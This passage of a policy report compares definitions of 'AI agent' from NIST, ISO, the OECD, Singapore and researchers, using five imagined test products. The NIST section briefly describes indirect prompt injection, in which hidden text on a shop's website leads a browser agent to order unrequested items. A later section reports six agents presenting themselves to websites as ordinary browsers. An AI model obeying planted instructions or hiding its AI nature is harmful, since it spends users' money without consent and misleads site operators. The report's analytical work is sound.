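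| Rapid elasticity | Capacity can grow and shrink quickly with demand | Double the workload, then halve it |
| Measured service | The provider meters use, and both sides can see the figures | Read the usage report |

Mell and Grance wrote their definition of cloud computing for federal agencies, and others were free to ignore it. Agencies had a pressing need for one because in December 2010 the government had told them to choose cloud services by default whenever a secure, reliable and affordable one existed.

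The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, then made the definition a condition of sale. GSA's *Special Item Number (SIN) 518210C Ordering Guide* (2022) limits the cloud category to services that meet NIST's definition and states that a service "must possess all of the above five characteristics". Software that runs in the cloud or manages cloud services, but is not itself cloud-based, belongs in the ordinary software category. The price list of HIPAA Vault (2021), a hosting company, reproduces contract terms containing the same rule. More than 400 vendors were selling through the category by June 2022, and GSA assures buyers that these vendors have demonstrated "adherence to NIST cloud characteristics".

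The definition later gained legal force. FedRAMP is the programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. *Reforming FedRAMP*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes it as mandatory for all federal cloud deployments except those inside a federal facility that serve a single organisation. For this programme, the US Code, as published by govinfo, now defines "cloud computing" as NIST's document "or any successor document" does. Whether a service counts as a cloud service therefore affects which security review it must pass.

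Even so, officials disagreed about how to apply the definition. When auditors asked the Defense Department for its cloud contracts from 2011 to 2014, the department's information office listed three for the Army, but the Army's own contracting office counted nine. The information office also listed two possible contracts for the Navy, which said it had none in operation. The DoD Inspector General's report *DoD Needs an Effective Process to Identify Cloud Computing Service Contracts* (2015) traced the discrepancies partly to the definition. The information office thought a service could be a cloud without all five characteristics, while the Air Force thought it needed every one. Navy officials found "self-service" and "broad network access" hard to pin down. Another defence agency concluded that the answer depended on individual perspective, citing its e-mail service, which staff could reach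 from anywhere but whose storage did not expand automatically. Because the department did not know which services it had moved to the cloud, it could not work out whether the move had saved money.

NIST was slow to respond to this kind of uncertainty. Simmon's *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST 800-145* (2017) is a draft of NIST's instructions for deciding whether a service qualifies as cloud computing. NIST published the final version in 2018, more than six years after the definition.

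### Why NIST's definition lasted

The main difference between NIST's cloud definition and IEEE 2755 was that vendors had to satisfy NIST's five characteristics to get a place in GSA's cloud category, whatever their advertisements claimed. No customer of comparable size required IEEE 2755 when buying automation software, so vendors lost nothing by ignoring it. NIST's definition did not stop cloud washing in advertising, but it gave government buyers a reason to refuse a mislabelled product.

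Checkable criteria helped but were probably not decisive. The Defense Department's confusion shows that the five characteristics were less clear than they look, and GSA's guide later removed one major doubt by stating that all five were necessary. RPA had a criterion at least as easy to check, since anyone with access to the bot could see whether human-written rules determined every step. But the industry had little interest in enforcing that criterion because it would have excluded the products vendors most wanted to sell.

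NIST also chose features that were less likely to become outdated. They describe how a customer obtains and pays for computing, so a provider can replace all its technology and still qualify. Deloitte's definition of RPA describes how the software works, so a product stops fitting it as soon as its maker adds a component that learns. A definition of "AI agent" that names today's technique, such as a language model calling tools in a loop, could become outdated in the same way.

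### Where the comparison with agents stops

Hardly any legal duty depended on the meaning of RPA while it was drifting, so the vagueness mostly wasted buyers' time and money. In the United States, some duties now do depend on it. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Its definition of AI excludes RPA "or other systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". These duties therefore apply to an agency that relies on a learned model to reject benefit claims, but not to one that uses a fixed script. The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for purely rule-based software.

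The meaning of "RPA" has drifted for a decade, though, and a product sold under that name may well contain a learned model. An official who relied on the name could exempt a system that OMB meant to cover. The phrase about human-defined rules is a better guide, provided the vendor will reveal how the product works.

Scripts and agents also fail differently. A tester can read the invoice bot's script and see what it will do on each screen. When the "Discount" box appears, the bot makes the same mistake on every invoice, which could spoil thousands of records but is easy to recognise and reverse. The shopping browser agent might cope with a redesigned checkout page that would stop a script, but it might also accept an insurance policy that the page has added to the order, on one visit but not the next. A company that mistakes a script for an agent will probably be disappointed by how little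 it can do. Mistaking an agent for a script is more dangerous, because someone who expects it to behave predictably may let it spend money without checking the order.

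## Definitions by ISO, NIST, the OECD and Singapore

Standards bodies and governments have also tried to define "AI agent". The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a definition in 2022. NIST, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and Singapore's government followed in January and February 2026. None of these texts is legally binding by itself. All of them cover the shopping browser agent and the coding agent, but they differ on the simpler test products and on whether "agentic AI" means the same thing as "AI agents".

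### ISO's automated entity

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, SC 42, produced a vocabulary called *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, usually cited by its number, 22989. It came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that can sense its environment, respond to it and take "actions to achieve its goals".

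The vocabulary defines an "automated" system as one that works without human intervention "under specified conditions". The invoice bot does so as long as the invoices arrive in the right format, and it senses and responds by reading one screen and typing into another. The definition of an AI agent uses the even broader term "entity" instead of "AI system", which the vocabulary defines three entries later, so it doesn't require a learned model, or any AI at all.

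The phrase "its goals" is unclear. ISO defines an AI system as serving "human-defined objectives", but the definition of an agent doesn't specify whose goals count. The invoice bot and a thermostat both have goals if the programmer's purpose is enough, but neither does if the software itself must represent a goal and choose its actions accordingly.

ISO does not require an agent to be autonomous, and it defines autonomy unusually strictly. A system is autonomous only if it can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. ISO calls a system that operates under such constraints "heteronomous". All five test products are heteronomous. Even the coding agent has a developer who sets its task and reviews the result, and to be autonomous it would have to be able to abandon that task and choose another. By this standard, most of the "autonomous agents"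 that vendors advertise are only automated, so requiring autonomy would have excluded them from ISO's definition of an agent.

SC 42 is updating the vocabulary, but its draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC (2025), does not change the entry for "AI agent". The draft went to a vote between August and November 2025. It adds "large language model", "prompt" and "retrieval-augmented generation system". The last term means software that looks up relevant data before it generates an answer, which describes the document chatbot exactly. ISO registered another amendment in October 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* (2025), but the title does not indicate its subject.

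New ISO work on agents is at an early stage. In ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), one working group listed data management for agentic AI among its plans for the next 12 months. Another listed "identifying potential projects" on AI agents in its 36-month plans.

Other standards writers already use the 2022 wording. oneM2M, which writes specifications for connected devices, repeats ISO's definition and then describes agentic AI systems as using foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) to reason through several steps. A thermostat arguably fits ISO's definition but not oneM2M's description of agentic systems.

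### NIST's model and scaffold

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, took a narrower view in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* of 8 January 2026. It described agent systems as consisting of "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for taking "discretionary actions", a phrase that implies some choice about what to do. The request covered only systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".

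NIST's scope requires both a generative model and a scaffold, so it excludes the invoice bot, which has neither. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot, a textbook agent in reinforcement learning, would also fall outside the scope because the component that decides whether to search or recharge generates no content.

This narrowness suited NIST's purpose because CAISI wanted to hear about the new risks that come from putting machine learning models inside agents, rather than about flaws that agents share with other software. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Hidden text on a shop's website might make the shopping browser agent order something its user never asked for. The same text on an invoice would have no effect on the invoice bot, which only copies the fields named in its script.

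NIST also left out chatbots and retrieval systems "not orchestrated to act autonomously", unless the information bore directly on the security of agents. That excludes the document chatbot. Being called a chatbot doesn't exclude the refund chatbot, because it issues refunds without approval and a refund is a lasting change.

NIST dropped the technical detail when it launched a wider programme on 17 February. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" and gives examples such as writing code, managing calendars and shopping. NIST also expects agents to work securely "on behalf of" their users, an element of authority that was not in the January notice.

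A short description is reasonable in an announcement, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had already left out the same detail when it summarised NIST's January notice. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agent systems as designed to "perceive their environment, make decisions, and take actions" towards goals without constant human intervention. Someone who read only this summary might think that NIST wanted to hear about rule-based warehouse robots.

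NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes an initiative with three parts: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity. The planned guidelines are voluntary. NIST also promises security evaluations that will help with "consumer comparison". If it publishes such comparisons, it will need more than the phrase "capable of autonomous actions" to decide which products to include.

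*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, spring 2026) reports that commenters responding to NIST widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also thought that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NIST had asked directly about threats unique to agents and about barriers to adoption, and people who worry about agent security were more likely to reply. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

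### The OECD's comparison of 18 sources

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, compared existing definitions. PPC Land, a trade site for online marketers, reports that the paper reviewed 18 sources and mapped each to the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for some objective, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

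| Element | How often it appeared in definitions of agents |
|---|---|
| Objectives | In all 18 sources |
| Outputs, usually actions | In all 18 sources |
| Autonomy | In most |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently |
| Inference | Frequently, but often only implied |
| Data and input | In 4 sources |

The two universal elements, objectives and outputs, can't distinguish agents from other AI, because under the OECD's definition every AI system has both, even a spam filter. The more useful finding is that an agent's outputs are typically actions, which it takes with some autonomy. Basing the comparison on the OECD's definition of an AI system also limited what it could find. It had no heading for permission, which is central to agency law but is not an element of that definition.

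*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's website, defines AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and "adapt to changing inputs and contexts". The phrase "a degree of autonomy" excludes very little, but the requirement to adapt excludes the invoice bot, which stops or makes mistakes when a screen changes.

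Agentic AI, by contrast, "generally refers to" systems of "multiple co-ordinated AI agents" that divide up tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. Aranda and Sugimoto separated the terms because the industry uses them interchangeably, even though coordinated systems are more complex and can operate in less predictable settings. PPC Land adds that the distinction affects who is liable and how to organise oversight. Suppose one agent plans a trip, another books the flights and a third pays. If the traveller ends up in the wrong city, it may be hard to work out which agent made the mistake and where a person should have checked its work.

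But the number of agents is a poor guide to risk. The coding agent works alone, so it is not agentic AI in the OECD's sense, even though it can run for hours without anyone approving its commands. Three agents that sort, summarise and file complaints come closer to the definition, though they could do much less damage. NIST lists "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for the same systems, and treats systems with several sub-agents as a more expansive kind. The French research institute Inria (2026), which cites the OECD paper, writes that "all of the definitions" it examined stress collaboration between several agents, but NIST's definition does not.

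The paper also separates autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which includes forming goals independently and reasoning over the long term. A thermostat has autonomy in this sense but no agency. ISO's strict definition of autonomy, which includes the ability to change goals, is therefore closer to what the OECD calls agency. An engineer using ISO's definition and an official using the OECD's could agree on everything a product does but disagree about whether it is autonomous.

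The OECD's four levels of "action autonomy", as PPC Land describes them, are more informative than either word:

- no action: the system recommends, and only a person can act;
- low: the system acts if a person approves;
- medium: the system acts unless a person stops it;
- high: the system acts without human involvement.

The refund chatbot is at the high level for refunds below its limit. Above the limit, it is at the low level if it issues refunds after a staff member approves them, or at the no-action level if staff issue the refunds. A regulator could learn more from the chatbot's grades above and below the limit, plus the limit in dollars, than from knowing whether the product is an agent.

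The paper's adoption figures come partly from a survey of software developers by the website Stack Overflow, which received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. About half of respondents used AI agents in their work or planned to. The survey defined agents as autonomous software able to work with "minimal to no direct human intervention" and did not mention tools or adaptation, so it did not measure the use of agents in the OECD's sense. The agents that respondents most often reported using included ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Both can do agentic work, but many people use them only to answer questions or suggest code, and some respondents may have counted that as using an agent.

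### Singapore's guidance for organisations

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI mainly for organisations that deploy agents. The digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), says the framework builds on a 2020 framework for AI in general. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes its four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and enable end users to take responsibility.

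Law firms summarise the framework's subject differently. A Bird & Bird note, republished by Conventus Law as *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, describes agentic AI as agents that "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions" to achieve objectives on behalf of users. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) describes "self-managing AI systems" that act, adapt to new information and interact with other agents and systems to complete tasks on behalf of humans.

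Both summaries combine what a system can do with whom it acts for. Planning appears only in Bird & Bird's, while adaptation and interaction appear only in Withers'. The difference matters for the refund chatbot, which adapts to what a customer writes and interacts with the payment system but may do no planning beyond checking an order and paying. It's also unclear whether the chatbot acts on behalf of a user, since it acts for the company but the person using it is a customer seeking a refund.

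Neither question matters much under voluntary guidance. A retailer unsure whether its chatbot counts as an agent can follow the advice anyway, at modest cost. It gains nothing by deciding that the chatbot isn't one, because organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, according to Bird & Bird's note. The framework covers agents that a company buys as well as those it builds.

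### The test products under all four

The OECD defines "AI agent" and "agentic AI" separately, and the table uses its definition of "AI agent". The Singapore entry comes from Bird & Bird's summary of the framework.

| Product | ISO | NIST, January 2026 | OECD | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | Disputed: has a goal only if its programmer's purpose counts | No: contains no generative model | No: cannot adapt | No: plans nothing |
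| Document chatbot | Disputed: an answer may or may not be an action | No: changes nothing outside itself | Disputed: an answer may or may not be an action | No: takes no action beyond answering |
| Refund chatbot | Yes | Disputed: qualifies only if the model, not ordinary code, decides on refunds | Yes | Disputed: may not plan, and acts for the company |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
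| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree that the two products that can do the most without supervision are agents, and a company selling either could not plausibly deny it. The disputes concern products whose makers can choose what to call them. A buyer could settle the dispute under NIST's wording by finding out whether a model or a fixed rule approves the refund chatbot's refunds. Inspecting that chatbot would also show whether it plans, but not whether serving a company's customers counts as acting on behalf of users. The other three disputes are purely about what words mean, because no fact about the software would establish whether a programmer's purpose is the invoice bot's goal, or whether the document chatbot's answer is an action.

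Under the OECD's narrower term, all five rows would read "no". None of the products, as described, consists of several coordinated agents.

### Why standards bodies favour breadth

ISO wrote its vocabulary partly for committees that write other standards, which can add their own conditions. A committee on hospital software, for example, can take "AI agent" from ISO/IEC 22989 and limit its rules to agents that handle patient records. Widening a narrow definition would be harder, because anything it left out would need a new term.

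Broad wording is probably also easier to agree on. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that SC 42 has 49 participating national members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. The OECD paper incorporated comments from 16 national delegations and from business and civil society groups. Any of these participants could object to a specific threshold, such as ten minutes of unsupervised work, and some would represent companies with products just above it.

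Standards also take a long time to change. SC 42 was still voting on a definition of "large language model" almost three years after ChatGPT came out. If it had tied "AI agent" to the leading technique of 2022, the entry might already be obsolete. NIST could name today's technique because it was writing a request with a deadline of 9 March 2026, and it can change the wording next time.

A broad definition makes sense for guidance, because missing a dangerous product is worse than spending a little time on one that didn't need attention. Guidance can also leave matters of degree to the reader's judgement. The OECD doesn't specify how long an "extended period" is or how little supervision is "minimal", but a security engineer doesn't need exact thresholds to decide what to test first.

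### When someone borrows the wording

Anyone applying a contract, a certificate or a law has to decide whether each product counts as an AI agent. Suppose a bank requires its suppliers to report every "AI agent" as ISO defines it. A cautious supplier would report its invoice bots and perhaps its thermostats, and the bank would have to search a long list for the few systems that worried it. NIST's wording would make the list shorter, but would leave out a trading program that moves millions of dollars using an older kind of model.

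Mixing sources is riskier still. A lawyer might copy NIST's phrase about "autonomous actions" into a contract and add that technical terms have the meanings given in ISO/IEC 22989. The supplier could then argue that the clause covers none of the five test products, because they all work under someone's control or oversight and so aren't "autonomous" in ISO's sense. A court might reject that reading, but the bank would still have to pay legal fees to contest it.

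SC 42 has already published requirements for bodies that audit and certify how organisations manage AI. If a certificate stated that a company controls all its "AI agents", the auditor would have to decide which systems count as agents. Two competent auditors could count different systems and both be right, and a customer comparing two certified companies would not know that the auditors had counted differently.

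ISO warns that its drafts may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". Legislators don't have to wait for a formal standard, though, and California's SB 1106 borrows wording from the OECD's working paper. Under the bill, the OECD's phrases would determine who has a duty, so companies would have a reason to look for ways to fall outside them. A developer might add a brief human check and argue that supervision was no longer minimal, or merge several agents into one and argue that nothing was left to coordinate.

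*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven laws and policy frameworks, including the OECD's AI principles, argues that they share a structural failure to keep up with how agentic systems work. It says this failure creates safe harbours for the design decisions that "actually determine whether an agentic system causes harm". The criticism is fair for binding rules but applies less to voluntary ones, because they impose no duties from which a company would need protection.

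Anyone who borrows a definition can add a threshold it lacks, as GSA did with NIST's cloud definition. The bank in the example could avoid the word "agent" and require suppliers to report any software that can spend money, delete records or run commands without a person approving each action. That would cover the refund chatbot, the shopping browser agent and the coding agent, but not the other two.

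## Researchers' criteria: Bent's redefinition and the AI Agent Index

Researchers have drawn narrower boundaries than the standards bodies, partly because they need to know whether two studies of "agents" are about the same kind of thing. In August 2025, Bent, of Duke University, proposed a new definition of the word. In 2026, a team that catalogues commercial products chose to write a test for inclusion in its catalogue rather than define "agent".

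### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent begins with two papers from one leading AI conference, both with "agents" in the title. In one, the agents are language models that work in a hierarchy on medical decisions. In the other, they are programs trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Bent argues that using the word this broadly lets each benchmark test something different and may lead policymakers to adopt an obsolete or incomplete definition.

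Under Bent's proposal, a system must meet three requirements to count as an agent at all:

- **A measurable effect on its environment.** Its actions must change something in a meaningful and lasting way that an observer could detect.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It must pursue an objective through several planned steps and adapt to circumstances. A person may set the objective.
- **State awareness.** It must keep a record of how things stand, update it, carry it over from one interaction to the next and use it in decisions.

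A simple chatbot fails all three requirements because its answers change nothing outside the conversation, it reacts to the user's last message instead of planning, and it keeps no lasting record. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which might satisfy the state awareness requirement, but one that can only talk would still have no effect on its environment in Bent's sense.

A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, is an agent. It leaves the floor cleaner, works out a route, returns to its charger when the battery is low, and stores a map of the rooms. Bent doesn't check the vacuum against each of the three requirements. It probably fits the goal requirement least well, because its only objective is cleaning and it adapts only how it cleans.

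This result looks odd beside current marketing, in which an "AI agent" nearly always contains a language model. Bent criticises recent definitions for concentrating on language models, and wanted one that would also suit robotics and reinforcement learning.

### Five graded dimensions

Once a system qualifies, Bent grades it as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Bent calls the overall degree "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

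| Dimension | Example at the threshold level | Example at the advanced level | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm that picks up parts from set places | A household robot that chooses and combines utensils to cook | Threshold |
| Goal-directed behaviour | An inventory system that reorganises part of a warehouse as stock changes | A teaching system that turns "develop critical thinking skills" into a changing plan | Threshold |
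| Temporal coherence | A smart-home system that remembers recent temperature settings | A research system that connects a new result with failures months earlier | Intermediate |
| Learning and adaptation | A document sorter that its owners retrain from time to time | A traffic system that transfers strategies between districts | Its weakest dimension: cannot improve with experience |
| Autonomy | A trading program that stops when market data look wrong | A factory controller that reorganises production after an unprecedented set of failures | Intermediate |

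The grades show that two agents can differ in kind as well as in degree, which a single score would hide. Bent rates an assistant that manages a person's calendar, travel and phone calls as intermediate on four dimensions but only at the threshold level on learning, because it learns little beyond the person's preferences.

Bent describes the framework's grades as illustrative and says that researchers still need to develop measurable standards for them. The framework is also inconsistent about learning. Learning isn't one of the minimum requirements, and the vacuum qualifies as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience. Yet Bent excludes static expert systems, which apply fixed rules written by specialists, partly because they cannot learn.

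None of the five dimensions covers permission. Bent mentions a proposal by Whitt to measure separately how far a system is "actually authorized" to represent its user, but doesn't adopt it. The shopping browser agent would therefore receive the same grades whether its user or a thief had given it the credit card.

### The objection that strict boundaries hinder research

Some researchers prefer an inclusive definition. Bent cites Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who sees a grey zone between a model prompted once, which is clearly not an agent, and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps, which clearly is. On this view, a strict boundary could stifle creativity and exclude valuable work.

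Bent accepts that a flexible term can help innovation but argues that "agent" is now so broad that it hinders scientific discussion. Bent thinks the five dimensions add precision while keeping the flexibility. Researchers could adopt the framework as they found it useful, so nobody would have to enforce it.

The reply is only partly convincing. The dimensions apply only to systems that already meet the minimum requirements, so they offer no flexibility at the boundary, where Ng's grey zone lies. Bent concedes that language models with tools are an edge case whose status depends on how a developer builds them. Most products that vendors now sell as agents are language models with tools, so the framework gives its least clear answers about the products people most need to classify.

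But the objection isn't strong either. A researcher whose program fails Bent's test can still study it and publish the results under another name. Strict boundaries would do harm mainly if conferences or funders used them to reject work, which Bent doesn't propose. The greater risk is that everyone ignores the framework. Bent expects its practical benefits to create "natural incentives for adoption", but the IEEE's voluntary vocabulary for automation software had little visible effect.

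### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is the dimension that matters most to anyone supervising an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades it in more detail, defining it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each of the paper's five levels corresponds to a role for the user. The paper illustrates them with an imagined agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. Its user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

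| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's advice along the way. The user can request changes but cannot take over. |
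| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off, but cannot steer it. |

Only the user's role changes in this example, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. Agency depends on the tools available. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

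So a high level isn't the same as a high risk. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about agents that can earn money by themselves, an ability that some AI companies treat as a warning sign. Suppose an L5 agent succeeds alone, while an L4 agent succeeds only after its user clicks "approve". The L5 agent looks more dangerous, but if that click is the only difference, the two agents pose about the same risk.

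Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a new tool would have to renew the certificate. An evaluator would determine the level by how much help the agent needed to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent would first work with no help. If it fell short, the evaluator would allow simple approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed.

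This procedure doesn't quite fit the definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how a developer designs the product, but their test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A badly made agent that gave its user no way to intervene would be L5 by design, yet it could fail every round of the test. A very good agent that always asked before spending money might pass without needing advice. Evaluators would need to report how much user involvement the product allows as well as how much help it needs.

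### How the AI Agent Index avoids a definition

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025. Kevin Feng also worked on the autonomy scale. The team surveyed existing definitions of "agent" and required every product to meet four criteria for agency, three of which had a practical check. It declined to choose among the existing definitions or add another.

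| Criterion | What it means | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | Reaches at least L2 |
| Goal complexity | Breaks a high-level objective into smaller steps | Can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Changes things, as well as conversing | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
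| Generality | Copes with vague instructions and new tasks | None given |

A product also had to have enough impact and be practical to study. To meet the impact requirement, it needed only one of the following: enough public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments. To be practical to study, it had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and able to do general-purpose tasks.

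These checks are easier to apply than Bent's requirements, since two people are more likely to agree on whether a product has write access than on whether its effects are "meaningful", but they still involve judgement. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations rather than experiments, so they did not measure whether a product could "reliably" make three calls. The number of calls also depends on how a programmer packages the tools. A refund might take three calls (find the order, calculate the amount, pay the customer) or one call to a tool that does all three.

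The autonomy check is also looser than its wording suggests. Staufer and colleagues say a system must at least be able to perform "the majority of tasks independently", and they equate this with L2. But at L2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work, so a system that does most of it alone seems closer to L3.

### From 95 candidates to 30 products

To find candidates, the team asked three AI research tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the most significant agents available. In one prompt, the team specified that "they should be actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". The choice of candidates therefore depended partly on how the language models interpreted "agentic", a word the team had declined to define. The team reduced this risk by comparing the results with other lists and consulting two experts on Chinese products.

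The search produced 95 names, of which 30 met all the criteria. An appendix lists the names but doesn't say why each excluded product failed, so the reasons have to be inferred from the criteria. Staufer and colleagues do explain that they left out GitHub Copilot because it is a narrow, coding-only product. They kept Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertises for coding, because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing code. They also say that the criteria exclude agents for legal analysis, which is probably why Harvey, a product for lawyers, was left out. OpenAI's kit for programmers who build agents presumably failed because it requires engineering skills.

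None of these reasons implies that a product isn't an agent. GitHub Copilot might meet all four agency criteria and still be excluded because it specialises, and a small company's product might be excluded because few people have searched for it. The list of 65 excluded names therefore doesn't help identify agent washing. It includes products from UiPath, Automation Anywhere and Pegasystems, which sold RPA before they sold agents. A buyer can't tell from the appendix whether those products lacked autonomy or were excluded for an unrelated reason.

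Inclusion in the Index is also weak evidence that a product is an agent. The Index includes Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which are platforms for building agents, and the team assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily create on each. A customer could also use either platform to build something that only answers questions, and the platform's inclusion would not justify selling that as an agent.

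The Index also doesn't show how many agents exist. The previous edition listed 67 systems. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* reports that that edition included open-source projects as well as commercial products, and its criteria included long-term planning and the ability to affect the outside world with little human intervention. The total fell to 30 because the team wanted to cover fewer products in more depth, even though companies were releasing agents faster than before. Since the total reflects that choice, comparing it with Gartner's estimate of 130 "real" vendors would be a mistake.

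### One product at several levels

Most of the 30 products have more than one autonomy level. In Staufer and colleagues' example, ordinary chat is L1, while a "deep research" mode in the same product is L3 to L5. They place Claude Code at L1 to L4, depending on whether the user has turned on automatic approval. The five browser-based agents are mostly at L4 or L5, and users of some cannot easily intervene once a task has started.

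The autonomy level of agents on business platforms changes when they go into service. An employee designing an agent on HubSpot's platform works with it at L1 to L3, choosing its instructions and permissions. The agent can run at L5 once the employee's company sets it to start automatically, for instance when a customer record changes. HubSpot requires approval for the agent's actions by default, but the company can turn that off.

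A rule for "L4 agents" would therefore have to specify a mode or setting, because a product's name does not determine its level. It would also have to make someone responsible for that setting. HubSpot cannot foresee how each customer will configure its agents, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues also found four products, including HubSpot's, that act autonomously but have no documented way for a user to stop them, whereas Feng and colleagues assume that the user has an off-switch even at L5.

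### What developers disclose

For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing their AI nature. That goes further than the evidence, because they did not test how the products behaved, and a product could disclose that it is an AI even if its maker had not documented this. The evidence on web traffic is more direct. The makers of seven products publish stable technical details that let a website recognise the agent. Six products explicitly present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

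The team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product, including safeguards, test results, outside audits and known incidents. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 (56%) were empty.

| Type of product | Empty safety entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser-based agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat products | 42 of 96 | 44% |

An empty entry means that the team found no public information, so a company may have run tests and kept the results private. In one of the eight categories, an entry may be empty because the product has had no known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found nothing in that category for 22 products, but leaving the category out only reduces the share of empty entries to about 54%, so it doesn't explain the overall pattern. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries before publication, but they sent substantive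 comments on only four of the 30 products.

Developers rarely publish safety tests of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found system cards (documents in which a developer describes a system's risks and test results) specific to only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper they count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. They may have used "specific" in different senses, since their entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the card for Opus 4.5, a model Claude Code can run on. *Further Details*, on the AI Agent Index website, compares the four with the 13 products that have the highest levels of autonomy, which leaves nine with no published safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

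Testing the model alone isn't enough, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the scaffold. If the model misreads a web page, the document chatbot will give its user a wrong answer, but the shopping browser agent could buy the wrong thing. Nearly all the products in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a buyer who reads a model's safety report could easily assume that it covers every product built on that model.

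Most of these gaps exist mainly because nobody required the companies to publish the information, not because "agent" is a vague term. All 30 products met the same four criteria, so their makers could hardly claim to be unsure whether they were selling agents. A clear definition would help legislators identify which companies to ask for the information, but it would not require those companies to provide it.

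### The test products under both sets of criteria

The table leaves out the Index's impact test, because the five test products are imaginary and have no search traffic or market value.

| Product | Bent's minimum requirements | The Index's agency criteria | The Index's general-purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | No: follows a script and plans nothing | No: cannot choose tools | No |
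| Document chatbot | No: changes nothing | No: has no write access | No |
| Refund chatbot | Disputed: moves money, but may not plan | No: performs one narrow function | No |
| Shopping browser agent | Yes: tracks its progress from page to page until it has ordered | Probably: handles vague requests on unfamiliar sites | Doubtful: only shops |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can use the shell for other work |

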